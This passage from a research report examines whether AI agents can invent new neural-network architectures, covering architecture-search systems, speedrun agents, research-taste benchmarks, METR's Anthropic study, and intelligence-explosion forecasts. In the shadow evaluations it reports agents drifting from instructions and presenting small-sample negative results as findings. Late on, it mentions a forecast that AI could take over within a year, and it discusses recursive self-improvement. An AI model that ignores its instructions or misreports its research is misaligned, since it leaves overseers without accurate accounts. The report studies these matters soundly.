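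The results in the other columns are less clear. A single test, again one of yes-or-no questions, accounts for over 40% of the gain in common-sense accuracy over Gated DeltaNet-2. On synthetic retrieval tests, which require a model to find a fact hidden in a long text, the overall average combines large gains and large losses. At about 8,000 tokens, twice the length of the training passages, the new design did worse than Gated DeltaNet-2 on both tasks.

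The search also rewarded models for completing a partly supplied answer, while the final test required them to write all of it. To save time, the search's retrieval test gave the model the first token of the answer and checked whether it could predict the rest. On the easiest task at about 4,000 tokens, the 150-million-parameter version of Context-First DeltaNet passed this test 98% of the time. When it had to write the whole answer, it passed 1% of the time, compared with 19% for Gated DeltaNet-2. The weakness disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters, where Context-First DeltaNet passed 99.6% of the time, but this could not have been predicted from the search.

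This matters for the experiments on how to organize a team of agents. Liu and colleagues removed one feature of the team at a time and compared the best design each version found, on a scale where Gated DeltaNet-2 scores zero.

| Team | Best score | Revisions that beat the design they revised |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No scientific profiles | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
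| Equal turns for every agent | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

The team without profiles found its best design on attempt 22 and never improved on it, while the full team found its best on attempt 68. Liu and colleagues conclude that different backgrounds help a team escape a dead end. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The published scores of the four architectures imply that roughly three quarters of the 1.04 came from the simplified retrieval test. The full team's revisions also succeeded less often than those of the teams without profiles or with equal turns, so its advantage comes from one exceptional design. Each version was run only once, so luck could explain much of the difference.

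### Do language models repeat familiar patterns?

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that language models keep proposing designs like those in their training data, which is consistent with the plateau of the team without profiles. In their system, LLMasTool, a program first extracts more than 1,400 building blocks from public code libraries. An algorithm then chooses what kind of change to make and where, and the language model only fills in the details.

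They tested this on image recognition, starting from a small MobileNetV3 network. Each version of the system generated 100 networks and trained each for one pass through the data.

| How the system chose changes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 24.21% |
| Model writes the whole network as code | 28.62% |
| Model chooses edits to a structured description | 33.44% |
| Algorithm chooses the direction, with less left to the model | 36.18% |
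| Algorithm also repeats and favors successful kinds of change | 40.78% |

Accuracy rose as the language model's role shrank. When the researchers replaced the extracted blocks with basic ones, the full system's accuracy fell from 40.78% to 33.21%, so much of its success came from components that people had already designed. The language model was Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than GPT-6 Astra, and a stronger model might need less help. Training for only one pass favors networks that learn quickly at first, which aren't always the best in the end.

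Loo and Braga-Neto (2026) recorded the habit in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*. Their agents used five types of block to design networks that approximate solutions to physics equations. In 99.8% of 4,817 decisions, the language model chose to combine blocks from different families. When simple rules replaced the language model, the resulting networks were about as accurate, though often less varied. The prompt had asked for diversity, which explains part of the preference, and this model was also small.

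In AgentNAS, Jeong and colleagues split the work between a language model and a conventional evolutionary search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 designs a complete network, then marks up to 20 places where a part could change and writes up to eight alternatives for each. The search then looks for the best combination. The system had the best published result on 11 of 17 small tasks, ranging from recognizing hand gestures to predicting who won a chess game. The language model's network had already beaten the earlier results on 10 of them before the search.

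Here too, the model improved quickly and then stalled. On several tasks, switching to evolutionary search at that point worked better than asking the model for more designs. In ten repetitions on six of the tasks, the evolutionary search gave a statistically significant improvement on three.

The options in a search space mattered more than the method of searching it. Random search did about as well as evolution within the spaces that the model wrote. On one image task, 160 random tries in such a space reached an error of 11.28%, while 1,000 random tries in a general-purpose, human-designed space reached 69.10%. The model had therefore taken over the job of choosing good options, which people used to do. But on a fluid-flow problem, all three models tested proposed a network type that is already standard for such problems, and the search improved on it only when one of the models had included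 a useful alternative.

Jeong's team and Yoshimura's disagree about how much to leave to the model, but agree that it shouldn't do all the searching. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) also adds structure to the search, but starts with no network at all. It keeps a family tree of designs and scores each branch by its best descendants, so a design that does poorly at first can still be developed if some of its variants succeed, whereas ordinary evolutionary search might drop it. The resulting networks had an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, lower than those from the other search methods in the comparison.

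EvoTreeNAD had an empty starting point, but its language model had learned from human designs. AutoML-Zero, which built programs from basic mathematical operations, came closer to starting from nothing.

### What people supplied

| System | Problem | Starting design | What agents could change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | Cheaper attention for text | DeltaNet | The code of one type of layer | Loss, benchmarks and a language model's opinion |
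| Liu and colleagues' team | Better memory of fixed size | Gated DeltaNet-2 | The memory, how it updates and how the model reads it | Text prediction, common sense and retrieval |
| AgentNAS | 17 small prediction tasks | None | The whole network and its training recipe | Accuracy or error on held-out data |
| LLMasTool | Image recognition | ResNet-32 or MobileNetV3 | Blocks and their settings, within size limits | Accuracy |
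| EvoTreeNAD | Image recognition, including medical images | None | The whole network and its loss function | Result after short training, with credit for small size |
| Loo and Braga-Neto's agents | Equations from physics | Networks from several known families | Two to eight blocks of five types, and their settings | Mostly accuracy, with some credit for robustness, small size and novelty |

The two systems that produced text models had the least freedom. ASI-ARCH instructed its agents to make bold changes but keep the layer's inputs, outputs, width and number of heads. It also ruled out ordinary attention, and therefore the transformer, because it takes too much computation on long texts. Liu and colleagues fixed the depth, the width and everything outside the memory layer.

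Such restrictions make experiments comparable and save compute, but they also mean that people had already decided where an improvement should come from. One part of this preparation seems possible to automate, since ASI-ARCH did about as well in a short test when GPT-5.5, rather than the researchers, chose the papers for the system's notes.

The largest laboratories have published much less than academic groups about agents that design architectures. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the better versions. According to the ASI-Evolve paper, it improved the code behind FlashAttention, which made attention faster without changing what it calculates. The largest laboratories have far more compute than the academic groups and good reasons to keep a successful design secret, so they could already be using an architecture designed by agents without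 outsiders knowing.

### Does any result count as a paradigm shift?

No published result meets the definition of an architecture shift, which requires a new default that does the field's central job through a different kind of operation. None of these designs has become a default, and the text models don't carry information between words in a new way. ASI-ARCH's best layers still use the delta rule, with extra paths and gates around it, and Context-First DeltaNet still stores keys and values in a matrix.

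Context-First DeltaNet counts as a structural innovation, though a small one. The agents connected two kinds of memory in a new order, found that the order mattered, and improved on a strong human design. Borrowing from Parallax doesn't disqualify it, since the transformer also borrowed parts from earlier work. But adding a vector is a smaller change than the transformer's removal of the operation that text models had depended on.

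These results don't rule out agents doing more. The rules of most of these searches excluded a new paradigm, as those of the earlier automated searches had. AgentNAS and EvoTreeNAD allowed much larger changes, but tested them on small tasks where convolutional networks already work well. A design that needs as much data as the vision transformer would probably have done badly on those tasks.

The scoring may also work against originality. In ASI-ARCH, original ideas made up a smaller share of the successful designs than of the rest. Perhaps the ideas were bad, but an unfamiliar design also has to beat a baseline that people have refined for years, and do so at 20 million parameters after one short training run. Human researchers kept working on neural networks through decades of poor results because they expected the networks to improve, while a search that ranks candidates only by their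 current score would have dropped them.

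## Are human researchers still needed for structural innovation?

Human researchers still seem to be needed, mainly to choose problems, come up with new mechanisms and decide what to scale up. In tests published up to late 2026, AI agents write and run machine-learning experiments well, and the best agents plan experiments more efficiently than human experts when a clear score guides them. Agents do much worse when they have to find the question or the new idea themselves. How long human researchers will be needed is uncertain, because agents are improving quickly and the leading companies keep their best evidence secret.

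### Five steps from a problem to a large model

To invent something like the residual connection, someone has to choose a problem, propose a mechanism, implement it, test it, and decide whether to try it in a much larger training run. Kaiming He and colleagues set out to fix the poor performance of very deep networks, proposed shortcuts around each block, and tested them at 34 layers before building a network with 152.

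Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into only two parts, engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them and working out what to try next. The five steps make it easier to see what a test of AI agents measures, because agents do only some of the steps in most tests. If people supply a fixed problem and an automatic score, for example, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen that problem.

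### What agents added to the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It started from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors submitted 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The contest defines the problem and how entries are scored, so contributors only have to propose, implement and test changes.

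Each record comes with its code, which shows where the idea came from. An analysis from April 2026, which used Claude Code to help read the submissions, attributed a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0-fold to adapted ideas and 1.6-fold to ideas invented for the contest, which multiply to roughly the total speedup. The analysis also graded each idea as shallow (such as changing a setting), moderate, deep or a breakthrough. It counted the Muon optimizer, invented early in the contest, as a breakthrough, and developers later used Muon for large models such as Kimi K2. More than a year later, people were still inventing new ideas for the contest, including a new form of attention.

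Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. *Aster* (2026), a paper on one of the agents, lists the speedups for three of them.

| Agent | Main change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Distributed training and gates on shortcut connections | 1.3% |
| Locus | Merging steps of the loss calculation into one program on the chip | 0.9% |
| Aster | More efficient use of the chip's memory | 1.6% |
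| Station | A minimum learning rate, and short passages first | |

None of the four reached the deep grade. Station did find a bug that people had missed for months, a setting that had no effect once the code was compiled.

Four agent records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and the analysis includes this caution. Many recent human records are no deeper. About a third of the records since January 2025 depend on an idea invented for the contest, and none of the agents' four do. But if agents invented at the same rate, there would still be about a 20% chance, (2/3)⁴, that none of their four records would depend on an invention. The public history also doesn't show how closely people directed the agents or how many attempts failed.

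In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect gave agents far more compute. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, competed in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. After about 10,000 training runs between them, Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

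This version of the contest fixes the architecture and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, so the record reveals little about structural innovation. The way the agents reached it is more informative, because they were good at combining and tuning methods but needed new human entries to keep improving. Claude Code found one of its most useful methods, Contra-Muon, in a contributor's public code, and only because a restart led it to check the latest submissions. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent beat the baseline.

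The agents also didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate before judging a new optimizer, so they may have dropped good ideas too early. This would be even more harmful in a search for architectures, since an unfamiliar design rarely works best with the old design's settings.

Agents tend to make cheap gains early and then slow down. The expenditure horizon, a measure from July 2026, is the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent. In the speedrun, cutting the training time by 1% takes a person about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500. An agent that gains 1.2% and then gets stuck therefore has a horizon of about $3,000, and people would do better than the agent with a larger budget.

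Six long agent runs started from a March 2026 record and had horizons between zero and about $3,000 after more than $10,000 of spending. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only random variation and vanished when the evaluators repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The cost of human labor is a rough estimate. The agents also wasted compute on experiments, but making those experiments cheaper would probably not have raised the best speedup they reached.

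### Can agents propose a mechanism that works?

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this more directly by asking agents to discover a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

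The agents had a clear goal and a way to measure success, so vague instructions don't explain the shortfall. But they were compared with only one technique, which was a successful one, and a typical human researcher with the same assignment might not have matched it either.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares ideas on a much larger scale. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the benchmark measures how closely these match what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. As a group, the proposals drew on as wide a range of papers as the human work and took up similar tasks and methods, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

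Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, found little sign that the mismatch reflected opportunities people had missed. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

### Planning experiments, with and without a score

Agents do much better once people have defined the problem and how to score it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well agents plan a series of experiments and interpret the results. The eight tasks include selecting training data and pretraining language models. Each tested model only describes experiments, and the same second model writes the code for all of them, so differences in coding ability don't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100.

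Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. The compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Agents are thus reaching the experts' results much sooner, but the results they reach by the end of the budget, which matter more for structural innovation, are still improving at the old rate.

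Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on tasks without a score. They used "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and its authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The two papers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026, concerned personas and TabPFN, a model for tabular data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the language model, and GPU time.

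The agents, which used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw agent software, did all the engineering without human help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality.

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring problems. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research. They proposed directions close to those of the human authors, but rejected them based on results from small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. They didn't respond creatively to flaws in the research design, and when automated reviewers pointed these out, they added caveats instead of changing the design. They were also bad at abandoning dead ends. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They managed their resources poorly and had spent less than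 half of their credit by the end. Finally, they drifted from their instructions, including limits on paper length.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software reproduced nearly all the problems, so they were not specific to one model or piece of software. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Opus 5.5, which did well in *TasteVal*, is newer than both models they tested, so a few months of progress may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

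### Choosing problems and judging proposals

A laboratory has more ideas than it can test, so someone has to choose among them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this choice for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one to the other.

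Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with those preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 did worse than people and perhaps only slightly better than chance. The test treats human opinion as the right answer, so it would penalize a model that recognized a good idea before people did.

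METR has seen similar weaknesses. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In June, METR (2026) had reported that Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

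The same pattern appears outside machine learning, in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### How much has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

None of these tests shows how much agents help a company that combines them with human researchers. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying this at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

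*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from speeding up further over the next year.

The estimates are uncertain. METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. METR also says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that the redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure or the finding that there are no obstacles.

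Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

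Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labor times experimental compute, tripling the rate with the same compute takes nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and suggests that the figure may now be around ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experimental compute probably didn't stay the same, since faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more of it. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress therefore takes about 3.5 times the labor if compute is fixed, but only twice the labor if experimental compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for growth in compute reduces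 AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training and experiments have separate budgets. This objection is reasonable, though it is based on Anthropic's incentives rather than its purchase records.

AI could have caused most of the acceleration without inventing anything structural. Since 2019, better data appears to have helped language models more than changes to the transformer have, so a company could move much faster by having agents filter data, write code and tune settings. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw signs this could change soon.

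### The case that people are still needed

Producing a paradigm shift is an open-ended problem, and the training methods behind recent AI progress work best on problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning can reward a model as soon as its code passes a test or its calculation comes out right. It may take months or years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so a model gets little feedback to learn from. The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* adds that the laboratories don't yet know how to train a model to have good research judgment. Finding out will take better ideas, and people currently have to supply at least some of them.

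People may also be needed to persist with ideas that do poorly in small tests, as the vision transformer did. The agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned their hypotheses after tests on small datasets.

This argument applies to some shifts more than others. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a transformer needs about a seventh of the compute an LSTM does. The budget in *TasteVal*, 40 hours on one H100, allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations at 40% of the chip's top speed. The diffusion model of 2020 matched the best comparable GANs on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. An agent that had thought of either model could therefore have recognized its value in fairly small experiments. In these two cases, coming up with the mechanism looks like the greater obstacle.

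Running more copies of an agent may not solve that problem, because copies of one model share most of their tendencies, while thousands of human researchers differ in training, interests and stubbornness. *IdeaTaste* suggests that surface variety isn't enough, since the models' proposals cited literature as diverse as people's did but still missed the approaches that people went on to pursue.

### The case that agents could do it without people

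Hall and Myers point out that AI is now solving very hard open problems in mathematics one after another. Results like these require new ideas as well as careful execution, so AI can evidently find a mechanism that people have missed, at least in mathematics.

Mathematicians had already chosen these problems, though, and an agent can use a proof checker to verify each step. Architecture research falls between mathematics and open-ended science. Researchers can state a goal in one sentence, such as matching a transformer's loss with a tenth of the compute, and train a model to measure whether they've met it. The measurement is expensive and may change with scale, but it doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste, so the poor results on writing papers and judging proposals are less relevant to architecture than they first appear. Owen and Bye's 15% result is harder to dismiss, because those agents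 also had a measurable goal.

It would also be unfair to require agents to produce a paradigm shift as proof of ability, since hardly any human researchers have done so. There have been three clear shifts since 2012. Bao, Lu and Li followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers, who are only part of the field. Even on the generous assumption that 50 of them helped invent one of the shifts, 99% had no part in any. An agent as creative as a typical researcher would very probably not have produced a shift yet.

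This weakens the inference from the agents' record so far, but it doesn't show that a field without people would keep producing architecture shifts. Human research as a whole has kept producing them, and nobody has shown that any number of agents can.

The speed of improvement is a better reason to expect change. Within about a year, agents in the NanoGPT speedrun went from pursuing apparent improvements that were only noise to making real gains, and *TasteVal* found them overtaking experts at planning experiments. The pace at Anthropic also surprised informed observers. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. But the steps of research may not all improve at the same rate. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found models still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding,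 so a forecast based on the fastest-improving step could be far too optimistic about the others.

People could remain necessary and still do little of the work. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times in some 10,000 training runs, mostly to see what an agent was doing. If a person only has to name a promising problem, notice when the agents are stuck and approve the large training run, a small team could direct far more research than it does today.

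## What does the record imply for AI forecasts?

The record is too short to date the next paradigm shift. With one shift in language models since 2012, the chance of another within three years could be anywhere from 1% to 64%. Forecasters who want a narrower answer either extend a trend in what AI can do, or model how much research gets done and how much progress it produces. As of late 2026, both methods point to very fast progress, but neither predicts when a new architecture will arrive or depends on one arriving.

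### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to extend past trends. Todd did this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, soon after Claude Mythos came out in 2026. The essay looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the trends merely continued, Todd expected something like artificial general intelligence in three to four years.

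Extending a trend in AI progress makes different assumptions about architecture depending on the trend. ECI has risen faster since early 2024, and no publicly known design replaced the transformer in that time, so extending its recent trend assumes only that developers will keep finding gains from better data, reinforcement learning and more compute. Ho and colleagues' efficiency trend starts in 2012 and therefore includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Extending it for another decade assumes either a second switch of similar value or enough growth in compute to keep increasing the gain from the last one, since Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the efficiency gain to methods that help more at larger scale.

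A trend line also takes time to reflect a change in slope. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute, and estimated that AI assistance was speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold. By November, METR estimated an overall speedup of about twofold at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Mowshowitz quotes a newer extrapolation by Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

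### Treating a shift as a rare event

Suppose instead that shifts arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of exactly k shifts in T years is then

e^(−λT) · (λT)^k / k!

For text, k is 1 and T is 14, so the best single estimate of the rate is 1/14, or 0.07 a year. To get a 90% interval, take the lowest rate at which at least one shift would have had a 5% chance, and the highest rate at which no more than one would have had a 5% chance:

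1 − e^(−14λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 0.004

e^(−14λ) · (1 + 14λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 0.34

The chance of at least one shift in the next three years is 1 − e^(−3λ), which is 1% at the low rate, 19% at the best estimate and 64% at the high rate.

A forecaster who must give one number could average over all possible rates, weighting each by how well it fits the record. Treating all rates as equally likely beforehand gives 1 − (14/17)², or 32%. A common alternative, which gives more weight to low rates, yields 25%. Nothing known about neural networks favors either assumption.

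The definition of a shift matters even more.

| What counts as a shift | Shifts | Years observed | Chance within three years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new default architecture for text | 1 | 14 | 19% | 1–64% |
| The same, plus the earlier rise of recurrent networks | 2 | 14 | 35% | 7–74% |
| The three clear shifts, pooled across three fields | 3 | 42 | 19% | 6–43% |
| The seven "pivotal" architectures in *A Decade of Deep Learning* | 7 | 14 | 78% | 51–94% |

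The pooled row counts 14 years for each of text, image recognition and image generation, and gives the chance for any one of them. Pooling narrows the interval, but requires assuming that the three fields share one rate and don't influence each other. The count also starts in 2012 because AlexNet won that year, and it includes AlexNet, which biases the rate upward. Without AlexNet, the estimate falls to 13%, with an interval of 3% to 36%.

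The forecast in the last row is for a much less dramatic change, since its list includes residual connections. Someone who says 78% and someone who says 19% may disagree only about what the word means.

If the rate is constant, nine years without a successor to the transformer don't make one any more likely now. But the rate probably hasn't been constant. Far more people work on neural networks now than in 2012, which should raise it, but researchers may already have found the easier ideas. If AI assistance doubled the rate, the best estimate for text would rise from 19% to 35%, still well inside the original interval.

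Transformers took a few years to displace LSTMs, so a design that becomes the default by the end of 2029 probably has to appear by about 2027, if it doesn't exist already.

### Modeling research effort

The remaining method treats progress as a product of research and models what happens when AI does the research. In the usual model, which Epoch AI describes, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, where r measures the returns to software research. If the stock of chips is fixed and the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

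| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any more chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. At r = 2, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in about 20 months, so some limit it leaves out has to slow progress before then. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

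This model doesn't represent architecture separately. A new attention layer, a cleaner dataset and a bug fix all count as research effort, which raises efficiency smoothly. That may be a fair approximation over decades, but over two or three years it matters whether researchers happen to find a large and unusual idea.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has the most developed forecast of this type. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer a method that tracks how much AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolate the speedup minus 1, so if engineers now work twice as fast as they would without AI, successive doublings take them to 3, 5 and 9 times their speed without AI.

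In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, their term for the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led the group to shorten its forecasts sharply.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
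| Self-reported speedup of labor, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters in the group now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The five methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several depend on data from one company or on METR's reading of that data.

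The forecast implies that AI will be able to invent architectures, since a company that needed people for that would not dismiss them. It depends most on an assumption about research taste, the skill of choosing what to try. In the median run of the filtered model, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. In direct tests, however, the best model in the *TASTE* benchmark judged proposals less well than people did, and the agents in the shadow evaluations kept pursuing approaches that weren't working. These tests cover safety proposals and academic papers rather than a laboratory's daily experiments, so they don't refute the assumption, but they are a reason to doubt the earliest dates.

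Other forecasters have also changed their predictions. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### Could automated research stall without more chips?

An AI workforce can produce ideas faster than anyone can build data centers. If most of the valuable ideas yield their gains only in larger training runs, the extra ideas won't help much until the chips arrive. For example, on the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows from 14-fold to 340-fold with 100,000 times the compute and no further invention.

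Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much this mattered in the past, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. As compute grew, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, efficiency would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to the transformer.

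The true dependence on scale could be greater. Gundlach's team assigned mixture-of-experts layers a constant 2-fold gain, but two studies cited by Forethought found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs, both growing with compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may also need scale, because small models rarely solve hard problems and so produce few successes to reinforce. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence.

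Anson Ho makes the same point about models of the explosion in a review for Epoch AI. Some models include only research effort, and others add the compute for experiments, but none treats larger training runs as a source of software progress, so they may attribute gains from larger runs to researchers. Ho also thinks that software has been improving about 10-fold a year rather than the 3-fold that many of these models assume, which would raise estimates of r. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

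Automated researchers might get around the limit by finding ideas that scale well from today's budgets, or many small ones whose gains don't depend on scale. They might also concentrate on data, which has apparently contributed more than architecture since 2019. Ho suspects that the first two approaches are hard, since people would otherwise have used them more already, but thinks that better training environments for reinforcement learning could be an exception.

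Scale dependence can favor an intelligence explosion if it starts later. Forethought treats each level of compute as opening a new pool of possible methods, so a company that begins automated research with training runs of 10³² FLOPs may have methods available that aren't at 10²⁷. Good ideas also become easier to recognize with more compute. Today even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so discovering the transformer would take less research taste than it did in 2017, which would help AI agents with weak judgment.

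The same reasoning applies to proposals to slow AI down. A cap on training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs would become less effective as better methods reduced the compute needed for a given ability. One plan for such a cap assumed that this compute falls threefold each year. If much of that fall depended on growing budgets, a cap would stay effective for longer. Restricting research while budgets keep growing would work less well, because larger runs would make it easier to see which methods were missing.

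In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) traces the feedback loop through three stages: more capable AI adds research labor, that labor increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, now thinks AI's labor contribution responds much more strongly to capability than he used to think. Over the period METR studied, ECI rose by about two years' worth of normal progress, and the labor AI contributed grew far more than he would have expected from that rise. The last stage also looks a bit stronger, because some of the recent speedup came from progress being easier to make.

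Chips could be the constraint in the middle stage. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while growth in its training compute did not speed up. Davidson takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. It also doesn't address the worry about methods that depend on scale, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing. Davidson cites METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months as evidence against that worry, but counts it only "a little" because METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

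Davidson's first version, posted six days earlier on November 12, was firmer. It said that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views and that METR's claim was evidence against the limit from scale, without the qualifier. In the revision, Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but may or may not happen, which is less confident than the AI Futures Project's conclusion. The caution seems right, because testing whether research can accelerate on fixed compute would require a company whose compute stayed fixed.

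### Who says that a new paradigm is needed?

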